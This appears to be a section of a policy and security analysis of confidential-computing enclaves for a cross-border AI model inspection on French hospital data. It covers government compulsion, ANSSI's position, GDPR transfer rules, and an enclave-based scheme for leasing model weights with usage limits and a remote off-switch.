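An order to add a copying function to the test program would fail if the hospital's key service accepted only one exact measurement, as recommended earlier, because the altered program would have a different measurement. If the service accepted any version from a trusted signer, a government could order the signer to sign the altered program.

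Governments have asked technology companies to weaken the protections on users' data. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI got into the phone another way before a higher court ruled. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after a reported government demand for access. Both cases concerned Apple's own products, but a cloud company similarly controls much of the software around an enclave.

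American companies make the chips in the medical test, whatever the nationality of the host. If Intel certified a key that was not inside a real chip, whoever held the key could forge a report that passed all the hospital's checks. A list of approved chips would not help, since Intel could certify the false key under a listed chip's identifier. The CLOUD Act seems a poor basis for ordering Intel to do this, because a chip maker does not hold the hospital's data. The US government would need another legal power, and if the order were secret, the public might never hear of it.

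Putting the server in the hospital offers some protection even here. If the key service connects to the server by a direct cable, a forged report from a computer elsewhere can't reach the key service. A hidden weakness in the chip would remain, but it would be hard to exploit if the server had no outside network connection during the test.

A physical attack requires someone near the machine. The American parent could send a technician to its data centre near Paris, and the French government could seize the server there. If the server is in the hospital instead, only France has easy access, which protects the French records but worries the Canadian developer.

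A government can also stop a test without learning anything from it. It could order the host to switch off the machine, or order the chip maker to withdraw the online service that checks for revoked certificates. In a November 2025 joint statement, the French and German cybersecurity agencies listed confidentiality, availability and control of infrastructure among the risks of foreign dependence.

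A separate key service makes outages somewhat more likely, because the test stops if the host, the key service or the link between them fails. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three work at once

0.999³ ≈ 99.7 percent

of the time. That means about 26 hours of outage a year, compared with 9 for the host alone. A regulator can tolerate this in a one-week test, but a hospital that relies on the model every day may not.

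Export controls work more slowly. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Those rules pose little risk to France today, but a regulator elsewhere might be unable to buy the hardware. A machine already installed would keep running after a ban, but if the maker stopped sending security fixes, it would become less secure and a strict verifier would eventually reject its outdated firmware.

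### The French agency's position

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has concluded that confidential computing cannot replace trust in a cloud provider. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) still recommends switching on confidential virtual machines where they are available, as an extra layer of defence. These machines make it harder for other customers to spy on them and for an administrator to read their memory directly.

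But ANSSI finds the technology "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Users who consider the provider untrusted or potentially hostile should change provider or run dedicated hardware in a controlled physical environment, where they can still use confidential computing. The dedicated hardware option resembles the third arrangement in the table, with the machine in the hospital.

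ANSSI's reasons go beyond physical attacks. It also notes that:

- cloud companies often insert code of their own into a confidential virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it;
- customers of current cloud offerings cannot verify every step from that firmware to the running application;
- a customer who uses the cloud company's key service has to trust the company again;
- nobody has evaluated these platforms under Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products.

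*A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2025) also finds that confidential virtual machines fall short in public clouds. ANSSI acknowledges that experts can already close the gaps in start-up verification on rented physical servers. The parties to a one-off inspection could probably afford that expert work more easily than an ordinary cloud customer could.

The agency also runs SecNumCloud, France's certificate for trusted cloud services. Section 19.6 of its requirements protects customers from non-European law, partly by limiting who may own the provider. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing alone does not meet that section, so an American company can't qualify just by encrypting its memory. The US think tank ITIF's *"Sovereignty Requirements" in French—and Potentially EU—Cybersecurity Regulations* (2021) criticised the planned rules as a trade barrier that would effectively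 bar foreign firms from government work and from serving more than 600 firms that run vital and essential services.

A cloud service with a SecNumCloud certificate still depends on foreign chips. In Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot*, the security researcher Francillon says the scheme does not directly require providers to prevent backdoors in firmware. ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, confirmed in January 2026 that every cloud service relies on components whose design and updates it does not fully control.

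Sellers of confidential computing claim more for it than ANSSI accepts. The security company CYSEC, for example, offers to protect virtual machines on "untrusted clouds", but ANSSI advises against relying on the technology there. The Gemini pilot team, in its argument about collusion discussed earlier, also claims more than ANSSI would. Intel and AMD are closer to ANSSI's position because they do not claim to stop physical attacks.

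theCUBE Research's *Security ≠ Sovereignty* accepts that such products fix a real weakness but objects to selling them as sovereignty. *How to deliver real data sovereignty*, by the journalist Branscombe (2026), is more practical, and recommends protecting data from legal access by managing the keys and considering confidential computing or a private cloud. For the medical test, ANSSI's objection seems right about an American-owned host under pressure from its government. It applies less to a machine in the hospital, where the enclave mainly has to protect the hospital from software that others bring in.

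### Whether using an enclave counts as a transfer

Running a program on patient records in an enclave counts as processing under the GDPR, even though nobody reads them, because the definition includes storing data, using it and making it available. The hospital therefore needs a legal basis for the test, and normally a data-processing contract with the host.

European data protection authorities consider personal data to be transferred when an organisation bound by the GDPR sends it, or makes it available, to a separate organisation outside the EU. If a French subsidiary runs a server near Paris, having an American parent does not by itself create a transfer. A transfer would take place if the parent obtained the records, for example to comply with an American order.

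The case is harder if the server is in the United States. In guidance from 2021, the authorities accepted strong encryption as a safeguard where a foreign company only stores the data and the keys stay in Europe. They found no effective safeguard for a cloud service that needs the data in readable form, if its government's powers of access go too far. An enclave doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the company's machine processes the data in readable form but the company cannot easily read it.

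In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people behind it, without being personal data for everyone who receives it. This helps the host somewhat, because it could argue that it can't learn anything about any patient from ciphertext without a key. But the test is whether the recipient could reasonably identify the patients, and a company that owns the server may have many ways to try. Until a court decides such a case, the hospital would be wise to treat putting data in a foreign enclave as a transfer.

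Reading full answers from abroad can also count as a transfer, even if the server stays in France. Branscombe (2026), in *True data sovereignty isn’t where it’s kept*, found the term "transfer by access" in a UK consultation on international data flows. The GDPR allows transfers to Britain because the European Commission considers British data protection adequate. But the hospital's national rule in this example is stricter, so the British regulator should still receive only totals.

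### What happens to the results

A model does not make personal information anonymous merely by rewriting it. Its recommendation that a 43-year-old with a rare blood disease double the dose of a medicine may identify the patient as surely as the original record. A total for a large group normally does not identify anyone, unless someone can combine it with other published figures. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information.

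Anonymous results can still be sensitive for a state. For example, a foreign government may be interested to learn that one region's hospitals often treat a particular infection. The Data Act's limits on foreign orders can protect such results while a cloud provider holds them in the EU. Once the regulator takes them to Britain, British law governs who can demand them. The hospital should therefore settle by contract, before the test, what the regulator may keep, publish or pass on.

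The developer should not train on the results without a separate agreement. If it used the marked answers to improve the model, traces of the patient records could end up in the weights. European data protection authorities consider that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The French hospital might then have a claim over part of the Canadian developer's product, and both sides would want to know that before the model went on sale.

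### Placing weights in a foreign data centre

When the machine is in the hospital, the developer bears the risk that the hospital has avoided. Any developer that serves customers from a foreign state's data centre is in a similar position.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and the French start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration of this case in 2023. In it, a "custodian" owns a valuable model and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own machines. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) lists the custodian's three requirements: the borrower must not be able to access the weights, and the custodian must receive reliable usage figures and be able to switch the model off.

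In Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the custodian ships a server with an Intel SGX enclave that contains the serving program but no model. When the borrower starts it, the enclave sends an attestation report to the custodian's own server. If the report is correct, the custodian sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server whether the user has any queries left. The custodian can grant more queries. It can also shut down its server, and the enclave then rejects every request.

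The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small model for medical images, and ran on CPUs. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the prototype was too slow for direct use and that some hardware attacks remained unsolved. Speed is now mostly no longer a limitation, since large models run acceptably fast in GPU enclaves, but the attacks of 2025 have made the problem of hardware security worse.

The institute imagined that the United States could lease its advanced models to allies in this way, protecting the model from the ally and the ally's data from the United States. But the ally would own the data centre and could use a national laboratory's equipment to break into the enclave. If it had already extracted the weights, the off-switch would be useless, because a copy can run outside the enclave without permission.

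The off-switch is also a problem for the borrower. A French hospital that had to get approval from a Canadian server before each answer would lose its medical assistant if the developer went bankrupt, the connection failed or Canada ordered a stop. The custodian would also see how often the hospital used the model. For a short inspection, the developer could instead approve a fixed number of queries in advance and let the enclave count them offline, but the developer could then no longer stop the inspection halfway.

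Export law may prevent the arrangement. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. If such a rule returned, the safer assumption would be that sending encrypted weights to a foreign enclave counts as an export, because the weights become readable inside a machine abroad.

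If an enclave leaks, a developer may lose model weights worth far more money today than a hospital's patient data, but newer models will overtake those weights within a few years, while a patient's diagnosis can stay sensitive for life. The developer can also limit its loss by submitting a model that is already on sale and keeping its unreleased ones at home. The hospital has no similar substitute for its patients' records. When one side has to use the other's building, this is a good reason to put the machine in the hospital's country and protect the developer with guards, a short test and a contract that assigns liability if the weights leak.
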